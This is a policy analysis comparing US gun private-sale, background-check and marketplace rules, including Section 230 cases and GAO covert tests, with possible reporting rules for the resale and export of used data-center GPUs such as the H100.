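Most people also obey laws they could safely break. A seller may use a dealer to avoid arming a criminal, or to avoid being the last recorded owner if the buyer turns out to be one. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a record could also disrupt trafficking that relies on buyers with clean backgrounds, since those buyers would avoid documented sales. The law might therefore do some good without a visible rise in checks. This is plausible, but their data can't test it.

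A register could reduce some of that voluntary cooperation. Grene, Dharani and Siegel (2023), in *Gun owners’ assessment of gun safety policy*, surveyed 1,078 gun owners in May 2022. When asked in general terms, 73 percent favoured universal checks, but only 20 percent would support them whatever the details, and 17 percent would oppose them regardless. About 22 percent would back such a law only if it created no register, and 25 percent would do so only if relatives could transfer guns without going through a dealer. So having to use a dealer puts off at least as many owners as a register does, which supports Kopel's complaint.

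Background check laws for private sales can be partly enforced. Without ownership records, police will rarely be able to prove old sales of old guns, but they could catch current sales. In Colorado and Washington, many police said they would not try. The CNAS draft for chips has no opening inventory, so it would start with the same lack of ownership records. An owner who had bought H100s in 2024 could say he had sold them before the rule began.

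### Gun deaths are a separate question

Studies disagree on whether universal checks save lives. Charbonneau and colleagues list four that compared many states over time and found lower homicide rates where the laws applied, and similar studies that found no benefit. Studies of single states have mostly found no change. In *Effects of Comprehensive Background-Check Policies on Firearm Fatalities in 4 States*, Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023) examined gun homicides and suicides in Colorado, Delaware, Oregon and Washington up to 2019. They concluded that extending checks to private transfers, as states now do, is not enough to reduce gun deaths significantly statewide.

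Laws that also require a permit to buy a gun have a better record. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) found that gun deaths in four states fell with licensing but not with checks at the point of sale alone. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) found the same pattern for homicide across 48 states.

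Because gun deaths are statistically rare, Charbonneau and colleagues studied gun robberies and assaults, which are more common. They compared five states with synthetic controls up to 2020 and found no clear effect. On average, the laws were associated with 0.5 more gun robberies per 100,000 people, with a 95 percent interval from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more. The usual rate was about 30, so the result is compatible with a fall of nearly a third. The study therefore doesn't show that the laws have no effect, though it gives no reason to think they have a large one.

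Homicides might hardly change even if every private seller in a state obeyed the law, because a check prevents a shooting only if several other conditions hold. The dangerous buyer must have a record that bars him, and the record must be in the database. After being refused, he must not steal a gun or get a friend to buy one for him. In an Illinois study that the 2018 paper cites, 42.6 percent of homicide offenders were felons. Some of the others would have been barred for different reasons, but many would have passed a check.

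Colorado's law may have saved some lives even though most sellers ignored it. The first year of private checks produced 260 refusals, though some were at gun shows, where an older rule already required checks. If a few of those buyers had meant to kill someone, the checks would have prevented deaths, but too few to show up in a statewide study.

Delaware is the one state where checks clearly rose after the law. Charbonneau and colleagues estimated that its gun robberies rose by 0.1 per 100,000 and its gun assaults by 1.9, both well within the margin of error. But Delaware is small, its crime rates fluctuate from year to year, and the intervals for both crimes run from about 15 fewer per 100,000 to at least 17 more.

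## What online marketplaces can and must check

Private sellers with no buyer in mind often look for one online. The website's operator can read the advertisement and may also handle the messages and the payment, so it could check or record a sale that would otherwise leave no trace. Federal law doesn't require operators of gun sites to do this. The Government Accountability Office's *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017) found no federal law specific to gun sales arranged online, so the usual rules for private sales apply.

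### What the operator of each kind of site can see

The operator of a classified site publishes advertisements, and the buyer and seller arrange the sale themselves. Armslist works much like Craigslist, but only for guns and related products. It makes its money from advertising and has let people use its main functions without an account. The operator can delete an advertisement, but it doesn't learn whether the buyer and seller met, what the buyer paid or who left with the gun.

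eBay knows far more about a sale. In a 2023 lawsuit, the federal government alleged that eBay helps sellers write listings, restricts private messages between buyer and seller, takes the payment, handles disputes and guarantees delivery. A company in that position knows which account bought the goods and can hold back the money.

Gun auction sites such as GunBroker have the seller ship the gun to a licensed dealer near the buyer. The dealer runs the background check and keeps the Form 4473, so the site's operator doesn't have to vet anyone. Most sales on a site with bidders nationwide probably cross state lines and would need a dealer anyway. ATF told GAO that a site's search tools affect how people trade. A buyer who can search only his own city is presumably more likely to meet the seller in person and skip the dealer.

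Because there are no licensed GPU dealers, an auction site for used GPUs would have to check buyers itself or pay another company to do it.

### Covert tests of online gun sellers

GAO's agents tested whether private sellers would knowingly sell to someone the law bars from having a gun. They answered recent advertisements on public forums and classified sites. In 72 attempts they claimed one of five disqualifying statuses, such as a felony conviction or a dishonourable discharge from the military, and they never received a gun. Twenty-nine sellers said they would not ship one, and 27 refused after learning that the buyer was barred. In five cases the website froze the agent's account, and in the other 11 the seller appeared to be running a scam. Agents paid two of the apparent scammers and got nothing.

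NRA-ILA's *You’ve Got Fail* (2018) pointed out that the agents had failed every time and called this an embarrassment for the gun-control lobby. Everytown (2017) said the same GAO report reaffirmed that the internet is an ideal place for barred buyers to get guns. NRA-ILA is right about the question GAO tested. Everytown was repeating ATF's assessment, which the 72 attempts could neither confirm nor refute, because a real felon would not volunteer his record and a private seller has no duty to ask about it.

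Also, only 27 sellers in the test clearly turned down a buyer because the law barred him. The agents wanted the guns shipped, and some of the 29 sellers who refused to ship might have sold face to face. Even if GAO had chosen the 27 at random, which it didn't, their refusals would be consistent with up to about 10 percent of sellers being willing to sell to such a buyer.

In 2011, investigators for New York City and Mayors Against Illegal Guns, which later became Everytown, got a very different result. They told 125 private sellers that they probably could not pass a background check, and 77 of the sellers (62 percent) agreed to sell anyway.

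Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. A buyer who says he probably couldn't pass leaves the seller more room for doubt than one who says he is a felon. The 2011 investigation tested in-person sales, whereas GAO's agents asked strangers to mail them a gun, which a seller might refuse for other reasons. The 2011 investigators counted a seller's agreement, while GAO counted only a gun that arrived. The sponsors of the earlier test were campaigning for stricter laws, so their choice of sellers deserves scrutiny, but their scenario is closer to an ordinary private sale. In 2001, GAO approached two people who advertised guns online, and both were willing to complete the sale in person.

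GAO's agents also tried the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. In seven attempts on one marketplace, they bought two guns, an AR-15 rifle and an Uzi advertised as fully automatic. Someone had removed the AR-15's serial number, so police could not trace it even if every earlier owner had kept records. The agents did not mention being barred from buying guns, and they stopped testing once they succeeded, so two in seven is not a success rate. According to ATF, most dark-web sites that claim to sell guns are scams, and prices seem to rise as deals become more covert.

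### Why Section 230 protects gun sites

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat a website operator as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. A website therefore generally isn't liable for what its users post, whereas a newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter it prints. An operator loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. For example, a housing site lost it for requiring renters to answer questions that housing law forbids, but kept it for discriminatory comments that some renters wrote in a blank box. A separate clause protects operators who remove objectionable material in good faith, so deleting some listings doesn't make them liable for the ones they miss.

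The leading case on gun sites is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Daniel v. Armslist, LLC* (2019). In October 2012, Zina Daniel Haughton got a restraining order against her husband, Radcliffe, that barred him from having a gun. He posted a request on Armslist for a handgun "asap", found a private seller, and paid him $500 in a McDonald's parking lot. The next day he killed his wife, two other people and himself at the spa where she worked.

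Her daughter sued Armslist. She argued that its filter for private sellers helped people like Haughton avoid background checks, and that users could flag an advertisement as a scam or as overpriced but not as illegal. She suggested that Armslist could have required accounts, or asked buyers to upload their criminal history in states that put it online.

The court dismissed her claims against Armslist. Private sales are legal in Wisconsin, so the filter had lawful uses and counted as a "neutral tool". Section 230 protects operators regardless of their motives, so it did not matter whether the company knew, or even intended, that barred buyers would use the site. One justice dissented. The majority's reading follows the statute's text and most federal decisions, but it leaves an operator no legal reason to find out who is buying.

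Two later lawsuits against Armslist suggest that removing Section 230 would not by itself make a site liable. Two federal trial judges refused to apply Section 230 but dismissed the cases anyway (Goldman 2021, *Armslist Loses Two Section 230 Rulings, But Still Defeats Both Lawsuits*). One case concerned Paul Bauer, a Chicago police commander. A private seller had advertised a pistol on Armslist, the buyer resold it into the criminal market, and another man shot Bauer with it in 2018. The other concerned Sara Schmidt, whose estranged husband bought a gun through Armslist despite a court order barring him from having guns, and killed her the next day.

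The trial judges dismissed the families' lawsuits because they did not plausibly show that the site's design caused the deaths. In *Richard Webber v. Armslist, LLC* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissals on other grounds. Wisconsin's legislature had made licensed dealers responsible for checking buyers and keeping records, and the appeals judges would not extend those duties to a website. They did not decide whether Section 230 protected Armslist. Goldman, in *Armslist Defeats Lawsuits Over Illegal Gun Sales*, concludes that operators often win such cases without Section 230 but spend more on their defence.

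Requiring websites to ensure background checks would probably have stopped the sale to Schmidt's husband, if the court order was in the database. In Bauer's case, a check would have stopped the first sale only if the first buyer had a disqualifying record. A record of the sale would not have saved Bauer, but it would have given police the first buyer's name.

### Voluntary bans and where sellers went

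Section 230 protects operators who remove listings, so a company can ban gun sales without becoming liable for the ones it misses. eBay banned gun sales in 1999, and Craigslist did so some years later. Facebook banned private gun sales in January 2016.

Some gun sales moved to other sites. Armslist's founder has said that he started the site after Craigslist banned gun advertisements. Other sellers stayed and disguised what they were selling. The 2011 investigators still found guns on Craigslist, and some Facebook users advertised a gun case at a price that made sense only if it included a gun. Other people presumably gave up or sold their guns to a dealer, but these examples can't show how many.

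A ban can also leave the authorities with less information. eBay handles payment and delivery, so it could identify a buyer afterwards. If a seller moves from eBay to a classified site, the site's operator may not know that a sale took place. The 2015 national survey found too few online buyers to measure this shift.

### When a platform has had to answer for its sellers

The federal government has twice accused eBay of breaking product laws through its users' listings, with different results.

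The first case concerned pill presses, machines that form powder into tablets. The Controlled Substances Act requires those who distribute them to identify buyers, keep records and file reports. The government claimed that eBay had failed to do this since 2015, and DEA's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* (2024) announced the settlement. Investigators found that hundreds of the buyers also bought counterfeit moulds, stamps or dies, which let them copy real drug companies' pills. Many pill press buyers had already been convicted of trafficking counterfeit pills.

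eBay denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of Justice settle over pill press sales* (2024). It agreed to strengthen its compliance programme, and the Partnership, which had monitored the trade for years, credited eBay with having successfully suppressed sales of the machines. Gilbert (2024), in *Stop the Presses! DEA and DOJ Fine eBay for not Reporting Sales*, notes that it was the first such settlement with an e-commerce company and the fourth-largest civil penalty under the Act.

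Pill presses are a close match for GPUs because both have legitimate uses, the danger depends on the buyer, and a report of the sale could alert the authorities. But eBay's settlement is a weak precedent, because no judge decided whether the reporting duty applied to eBay or whether Section 230 would have blocked the claim.

In the second case, *United States v. eBay Inc* (2024), the government alleged that eBay listed at least 343,011 parts for disabling vehicle emission controls, at least 23,000 illegal pesticide products, and 5,614 paint removers containing methylene chloride, a solvent that federal rules restrict. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled against the government, holding that a company "sells" an item only if it has title to or possession of it, and eBay has neither. Judge Orelia Merchant also rejected the argument that eBay caused the sales by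 promoting listings and processing payments.

On the claim about paint removers, Merchant accepted that eBay could plausibly be a retailer, since the rule for that solvent defines the term broadly enough to include internet sales. She still dismissed the claim under Section 230, because she agreed with eBay that the government was essentially faulting it for not removing other people's listings.

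The government dropped its appeal in April 2025 (National Law Review, *DOJ Moves for Voluntary Dismissal of Its Appeal*, 2025). The ruling therefore stands, but as one trial judge's decision it does not bind other courts. The appeals court for the same region has since ruled that a different company, EZ Lynk, could not use Section 230 to end a lawsuit at the outset, because the government had adequately alleged that the company directly helped develop unlawful vehicle software (Sidley, *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity*, 2025).

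The wording of a marketplace duty therefore matters. If BIS penalised a marketplace for leaving up a GPU advertisement, the company could raise the defence that worked for eBay. A duty to report completed sales would be easier to defend because it concerns what the company knows about a transaction, not what it published. The Seventh Circuit took a similar view in 2010 in Chicago's suit against the ticket site StubHub over unpaid taxes on resold tickets, holding that Section 230 did not apply because the city wasn't treating StubHub as a publisher. Congress could also avoid the dispute by putting the duty in a statute, as it has done for consumer goods.

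### Seller checks under the INFORM Consumers Act

Since June 27, 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to find out who their larger sellers are. Settlemyer and Woo, in *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool*, explain that Congress wanted to deter the anonymous sale of stolen and counterfeit goods. Both are lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, but they were writing in a personal capacity.

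The Act covers a seller who makes at least 200 separate sales totaling $5,000 or more within 12 months. Only sales of new or unused consumer products count, and only if the marketplace processes the payment, according to a summary in National Law Review. The Act therefore doesn't cover someone who sells 1,000 used phones a year, or someone who advertises on a classified site and takes cash.

Once a seller qualifies, the marketplace has ten days to collect a bank account number, a tax number and contact details, and another ten to verify them. It must also disclose some of this information. When the FTC published its guidance, marketplaces risked a penalty of $50,120 per violation. The law firm Wiley's *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case* covers the first enforcement action, against the shopping site Temu.

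The Act requires marketplaces to identify sellers but requires nothing about buyers. That suits a law against stolen goods, where the aim is usually to find the supplier, but it would not help anyone trace a gun or a GPU to its buyer.

### One used H100 listed by an individual

Suppose a man in Ohio lists one used H100 on a site like eBay, and a buyer in Texas pays for it there. The table shows whether each rule would require the marketplace to identify, record or report anyone.

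| Rule | Does it bind the marketplace? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM Consumers Act | No | One sale, a used product, and not a household good |
| Pill press rules | No | They cover drug-making equipment, and no similar law covers GPUs |
| CNAS draft | No | The owner reports, and only for more than 100 items with a foreign element |
| Export controls | Only if it knows of a violation | Nobody may finance or otherwise service an item knowing that an illegal export has happened or is about to |

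The INFORM Consumers Act applies only to consumer products, however many units a seller sells. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New Requirements for Online Marketplaces* gives the statutory definition of a consumer product as one "normally used for personal, family, or household purposes". A broker who sold 250 unopened H100s a year would easily pass both of the Act's thresholds, but a processor built for server racks almost certainly fails that definition. The marketplace would have to verify the identity of a shop selling 250 new gaming cards for home computers, but not that of the H100 broker, whose stock might be worth millions of dollars.

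The last row of the table describes the marketplace's only real risk, and a company can reduce that risk by not looking closely. A marketplace would have a problem if it read a buyer's message saying he planned to take the chip to Shenzhen without a licence and still released the payment. If the buyer kept quiet, the marketplace would be in the same position as a private gun seller whose customer doesn't mention his criminal record. Section 230 does not protect operators from federal criminal prosecution, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the company knew.

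The Chip Security Act could change this for chips headed abroad if the final text still lets the Commerce Secretary demand information from those involved in selling or distributing them. Under Merchant's reading, "selling" would not cover a marketplace that never owns or holds the chip, but "distributing" might.

### Should marketplaces be enforcement points?

The argument for having marketplaces report transfers is that there are far fewer marketplaces than sellers. A site that processes payments already has most of the information a report would need, so it could file one automatically. A private seller might not know that the sale had to be reported.

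A marketplace can also spot patterns that no single customer can. GAO describes an FBI agent who posted at least 280 gun listings on a legitimate website between 2005 and 2008, some of them repeats, and sold at least 51 guns without a dealer's licence. An operator that tracked how often he posted could have flagged him long before he was indicted in 2009 and received a two-year sentence. He would have fallen below the thresholds in the INFORM Consumers Act, because 51 guns in just over three years is about 15 a year.

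For GPUs, buying patterns might be more useful to check than selling patterns. If a broker bought used chips from dozens of small owners through one marketplace, the operator would see one account taking delivery of eight chips from one owner and 16 from another. Neither BIS nor any individual seller could see this pattern.

The objection to marketplace reporting is that sellers would leave. Gun sellers left general marketplaces that banned gun sales, and GPU owners need marketplaces less than hunting rifle owners do, because companies routinely sell equipment to one another by invoice and bank transfer. A broker who wanted to avoid a report could contact owners directly, or find them on a marketplace and complete the deal by phone. Smugglers would be the first to do this, leaving honest sellers with most of the paperwork.

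The objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a reporting duty, because a ban gives every seller a reason to leave, while a report filed by the marketplace puts almost no burden on an honest seller. Someone paying a stranger tens of thousands of dollars for a used chip also has good reason to want the marketplace's payment protection, and the 11 apparent scams in GAO's test show the risk of going without it. A reporting duty would probably keep most ordinary sellers on the site and push out some buyers with something to hide, who would then have to find owners willing to sell them an expensive chip privately.

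## How used data-center GPUs are resold

People who list a single H100 online are the sellers most like private gun owners, but they probably account for little of the trade in used data-center GPUs. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns companies that sell whole servers, often through brokers.

### Who sells, and in what quantities

Cloud companies own the largest stocks of GPUs, and they keep them for years before selling, even though Nvidia releases new models every year. According to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market study by a firm that values collateral for lenders, Amazon, Microsoft and Google adopted accounting schedules that assume their GPUs will last six years. Microsoft rented out V100s, two generations older than the H100, for about seven and a half years before retiring the service in September 2025.

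Some chips reach the resale market almost new. Barkr reports that Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, began appearing there in early 2026, mostly from cancelled orders and reassigned short leases. A larger batch followed in November, when the new BIS rule restricted renting computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s, a top Blackwell model, apparently bought for data centers with Chinese customers. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace, told CNBC that the rule had directly caused the increase in listings. The CNAS draft would probably require reports of these sales if the chips are already abroad.

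A start-up that fails or shrinks may sell all its servers at once, and its lender may have a say in the sale because lenders now accept GPUs as security. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023. Barkr says that some loan agreements let the lender confirm remotely that the GPUs are running, so a lender can know more about them than the government does. That monitoring presumably stops when the loan ends.

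Universities buy used A100s, the model before the H100, and presumably also retire some of their own. They probably sell these in small lots, through surplus auctions or equipment-disposal firms, but there are no published figures. Disposal firms collect old hardware from all these owners, then test, grade and resell it.

Independent brokers buy from any of these sellers and look for customers, sometimes through public listings. In autumn 2026, a hardware reseller called Core 4 Solutions listed a retired supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes 300 racks holding 9,600 A100s but doesn't name the previous owner. The listing later ended with no confirmed sale, according to Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*.

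Marketplaces for companies also handle large lots. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, which already arranged bulk rentals of GPU time, began matching buyers and sellers of used H100s and A100s. It had received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). These figures don't represent completed sales, and they come from a company advertising a new service. Compute Exchange also helps with shipping and closing the deal, so it should know who bought what, unlike the operator of a classified site.

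Small lots usually consist of one server with eight GPUs. Barkr's early transaction data suggest that these servers sell about four times faster than individual cards, because data centers buy by the server and a single card is useless without a compatible machine. A broker who buys eight servers would therefore do better to sell them whole than as 64 separate GPUs.

### What the buyer gets besides the chip

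A used GPU has no title document like a car's. The seller normally issues an invoice, and larger deals also have a contract. A disposal firm often gives the previous owner a list of the serial numbers it collected, as proof that it has taken charge of the equipment and any data on it. That list names the disposal firm but not the customers it later sells to.

The serial number stays with the GPU, and the server has a separate one. But no rule requires a domestic invoice to include either number, and an invoice that lists only "one server, eight H100s" is little help to an investigator trying to trace a serial number to a buyer. Compute Exchange (2026) says it offers buyers a test of a GPU's quality and condition before they pay. Such a test could also record the serial number, though the company doesn't mention doing so.

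Serial numbers can be copied. *The Information* reported that some customers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers containing Nvidia chips, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Grunewald and Fist anticipate this in their draft rule, which calls for whichever identifier on the device is hardest to tamper with. In practice that should be the GPU's own serial number, since a sticker on a server's case is easier to copy.

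A GPU's warranty may not survive resale. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that publishes a guide to used GPUs, leaves open what protection, "if any", a second owner has. Nvidia refuses to service or repair diverted systems. If second owners had to register with Nvidia to keep a warranty, Nvidia would have a partial record of resales, but owners who don't need support would have no reason to register.

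A sale may not involve moving the server. Barkr values an H100 server in a working data center with secured power well above the same server in a warehouse, so a buyer may prefer to take over the rack space along with the hardware. In that case, no delivery record shows the change of owner.

### What used GPUs cost in 2026

Published prices vary widely, partly because some are asking prices and others come from companies' marketing. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* is marketing from HOBI, a disposal firm. Laurent (2026) warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that his figures are asking prices from particular sales channels and don't establish a market-wide discount.

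| Hardware | Price per GPU | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000–30,000 | Barkr's trading range, April 2026 |
| H100 or similar, retired | $15,000–20,000 | HOBI |
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | Barkr's transaction range, April 2026 |
| A100 with 40 GB of memory, refurbished | about $7,800 | Laurent |
| A100, complete racks | about $6,200 | Core 4's asking price divided by 9,600 GPUs |
| A100, used card on eBay | $2,000–4,000 | A Reddit commenter quoted by Laurent |

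The two H100 ranges may both be right if HOBI's is closer to what an owner receives and Barkr's to what the next user pays. The difference of roughly $10,000 a GPU would then cover testing, shipping, risk and the middleman's profit. Barkr's A100 range seems high for the cheaper 40 GB version, which Laurent prices at $10,000 to $12,000 new, so it may describe the 80 GB version.

Barkr also publishes a monthly price index, adjusted for the mix of models sold. It starts at 100 in July 2024 and reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, after rising 7.65 percent that month. That doesn't fit easily with Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, which reports that used H100s cost as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 and then fell sharply in price. Barkr puts the peak in late 2023, at a little over $40,000. The $50,000 deals may have been exceptional, or other models in the index may have risen while the H100 fell. Barkr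 has a commercial interest in convincing lenders that GPUs hold their value, but its index is based on actual transactions as well as listings.

### Why scarcity delays resale

An owner with spare GPUs can rent them out instead of selling them, so the choice depends on rents as well as resale prices. H100 rents fell by 60 to 70 percent between their 2024 peak and early 2026 and have since partly recovered. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that since January 2026 rents have risen 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the H200, a version with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

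If an H100 rented for $2.50 an hour in January, it would earn $21,900 in a year of continuous rental, before the costs of electricity, space and staff. Selling it for $27,500 would bring in about 15 months' rent at that rate, but only 11 months' rent if rents rose 35 percent. Owners with customers therefore have good reason to keep old chips, and many had customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that renters had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026.

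This can reverse quickly. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that each new generation lowers the price of the previous one, and that a glut can make used prices collapse. After the November rule left some Asian data centers without their Chinese customers, the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19. A bigger fall could push many owners to sell at once. If the cloud companies keep their H100s for six years, those installed in 2023 would come up for sale around 2029. A reporting rule would have to be in force before then to cover those sales; if adopted later, it would start with the chips already spread among second and third owners.

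### How large the market is

There is no reliable estimate of how many data-center GPUs are resold each year. Barkr has transaction data but publishes only prices. It quotes an ABI Research estimate that companies earned about $42 billion from renting out GPU capacity in 2025, but that figure does not include sales of used hardware.

Adding up listings would not give a reliable count of resales either. The 9,600 A100s listed on eBay may never have sold. Several brokers can advertise the same servers, and a server that passes through two brokers before reaching a user would count as three sales of the same eight GPUs. It is also unclear what share of resales stay inside the United States, which determines how many the CNAS draft would not cover. Compute Exchange, eBay and the larger disposal firms could each count their own completed sales, and even rough totals would help.

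### Does Nvidia track resales?

After federal prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with smuggling GPUs to China, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that the company's export control system tracks all GPU transactions, including second-hand sales of older models, according to Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. The word "tracks" is Maruccia's paraphrase, so Rizzo may have claimed less. In 2026, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, for *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, that even fairly small exporters and shipments face "thorough review and scrutiny", but that statement is about exports and doesn't mention resales within a country.

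Part of the claim is plausible. Nvidia sells mainly to well-known partners such as server makers, so it should know where most chips went first. It may learn about some later owners when they ask for repairs, and it can follow large brokers and public listings as anyone else can.

But two American companies that trade a server have no duty to tell Nvidia, and many would have no reason to. When the Commerce Department earlier asked Nvidia how its chips had reached China, Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown. Nvidia would have had less need for inspections if it could have looked up each chip's current owner. Five people involved in smuggling told *The Information* that they had evaded Super Micro's checks.

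Nvidia also has limited legal incentive to track its chips closely. Grunewald and Fist argue that American chip companies often don't know where their chips end up, because exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations and BIS rarely uses its power to impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) put the value of diverted Nvidia products in the billions of dollars. It asked whether the board's audit committee regarded this as a material risk, and said it was unclear whether the public reports and indictments had changed how Nvidia vets customers.

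Nvidia probably monitors parts of the resale market, but the evidence suggests it cannot name the current owner of any given H100. BIS could easily test this by buying the serial numbers of 100 resold GPUs and the names of their buyers from disposal firms, then asking Nvidia to identify the owners.

### Eight servers from a closing company

Suppose a start-up in Colorado closes in December 2026 and sells its eight servers, which hold 64 H100s, to a broker in Texas. At Barkr's prices, the servers are worth $1.6 million to $1.9 million. The broker sells them one at a time to eight American companies. One buyer, in Florida, later sells its server to a company in Singapore. The table assumes that nobody knows of any planned violation and that each GPU counts as one item under the CNAS draft.

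| Step | Present US rule | Report under the CNAS draft | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up sells 64 GPUs to the Texas broker | No licence or report | None: both parties are American | Start-up and broker |
| Broker sells eight servers to eight US companies | No licence or report | None: all parties are American | Broker and each buyer |
| Florida company ships one server to Singapore | Licence, plus an export filing | None: eight GPUs is under the limit | Florida company, its customer, BIS and the federal export database |
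| Singapore company sells the server to another local company | Licence | None: eight GPUs is under the limit | Both companies, and BIS if the seller applies |

The first sale, from the start-up to a broker, leaves the weakest record. A gun dealer who closes has to send his sale forms to ATF, but a start-up that closes can throw its invoices away. If the sale goes through a bankruptcy court, a public filing may name the broker, but it need not list serial numbers.

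After the eight sales, only the broker can trace the start-up's servers to their new owners, and only if he keeps good invoices.

The government learns nothing until the GPUs are exported. Federal rules generally require an exporter to electronically file the details of a shipment worth more than $2,500, including the buyer and the value, and to keep its own records for five years. The filing doesn't require the GPUs' serial numbers. BIS already requires exporters to file special reports for some other exports, and it says the section covering those reports excludes reexports. To exceed the CNAS limit, a seller would need to send 13 such servers abroad within three months, more than the start-up ever owned.

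Whether the Florida company needs a licence depends on where the server is going and who owns the buyer. It would normally not need one if its customer were in Japan instead of Singapore. But a small seller could easily miss that it would need one to sell to a Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the requirement also depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*).

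Since January 2026, BIS has judged applications to send some less powerful chips from the United States to China case by case. The H100 appears to be within the limits on processing power and memory speed, though the exporter must also meet several conditions. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country (Federal Register, 2026). A seller in Florida who applied for a licence would therefore have a better chance of getting one than his customer in Singapore.

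If agents later found one of these GPUs in Shenzhen, they could use its serial number to trace it from Nvidia to the server maker and then to the start-up, where the official records would end. The agents could identify the broker if someone had kept the start-up's invoice. An invoice book without serial numbers would still narrow their search to eight companies. They could also search the export database for small GPU shipments, which might lead them to the Florida company unless it had shipped the server under a false description.

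In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the server had gone to a Malaysian data center, its arrival might also appear in those disclosures, even though the CNAS draft required no report.

The incentive to skip the licence has grown. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 Chinese buyers paid little more for smuggled chips than legal buyers paid in the United States. Earlier in 2026, eight-GPU B300 servers sold for about $1.1 million in China and roughly $400,000 in the United States, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. By November, sellers in Shenzhen were quoting a *Washington Post* reporter $3 million to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according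 to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The Shenzhen figures are asking prices for a newer chip, and an H100 server would sell for much less. But if the markup were even half as large, the Florida company could make more from one smuggled server than the broker made from all eight.

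## Chips that change hands inside servers, leases and company sales

When the Colorado start-up sells its servers, the owner, the user and usually the address of the GPUs all change together, so the sale is clearly a transfer. Many data-center GPUs reach new users without all three changing at once. A finance company can own a server that an AI company runs in a third company's building, and an investor can then buy the AI company without anyone moving the server. A reporting rule has to define which of these events count as transfers.

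### Owner, holder, user and place

Four facts about a GPU can change separately: who owns it, who holds it (has possession for now), who controls it (decides what it is used for), and where it is. The table covers these facts for six events. The last column assumes that each event exceeds the CNAS draft's limit of 100 items and involves a foreign party or place.

| Event | Owner | Holder | Controller | Place | Reportable under the CNAS draft? |
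|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a server that stays in its rack | New | New | New | Same | Yes |
| Owner moves a server to another of its buildings | Same | Same | Same | New | Yes |
| Lease of a server that stays in its rack | Same | New | New | Same | No |
| Rental of computing time | Same | Same | New, for the rented hours | Same | No |
| Sale of the company that owns the server | Same | Same | New | Same | It "may" be |
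| Lender seizes the server and stores it elsewhere | Usually the same until the lender sells | New | New | New | Yes |

Whether a chip has been transferred depends on its owner and location under the draft, but on its user and use under the existing export rules. If a Japanese finance company stops leasing a server to one Japanese company and leases it to another, that is a transfer under the export rules but not under the draft. State gun laws often count a change of possession as a transfer. Washington State's definition includes gifts and loans, so lending a friend a pistol for a month generally requires a background check.

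### One server or eight GPUs

The original controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip is in category 3A090 if its total processing performance, a score that combines its speed with the length of the numbers it handles, is at least 4,800, or about 30 percent of an H100's score. Some slower chips are also in this category if they pack enough performance into a small area. Category 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a 3A090 chip.

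A server with one H100 and a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs both fall in 4A090, because the category doesn't depend on the number of chips inside. In an eight-GPU H100 server, each GPU sits on its own module, and the eight modules plug into a shared board inside the server. The modules, the board and the server are all arguably 4A090 items, so a distributor could count the server as one item, eight, or even ten.

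The CNAS draft requires a report on "more than 100 items" but doesn't explain how to count them. Grunewald and Fist based their text on an existing BIS reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras, which are easy to count because each camera is clearly one item. They probably meant GPUs, since they call their proposal an AI chip notification and count smuggled goods in chips. But distributors sell and invoice servers, so a distributor who wanted to avoid a report could reasonably argue for counting servers.

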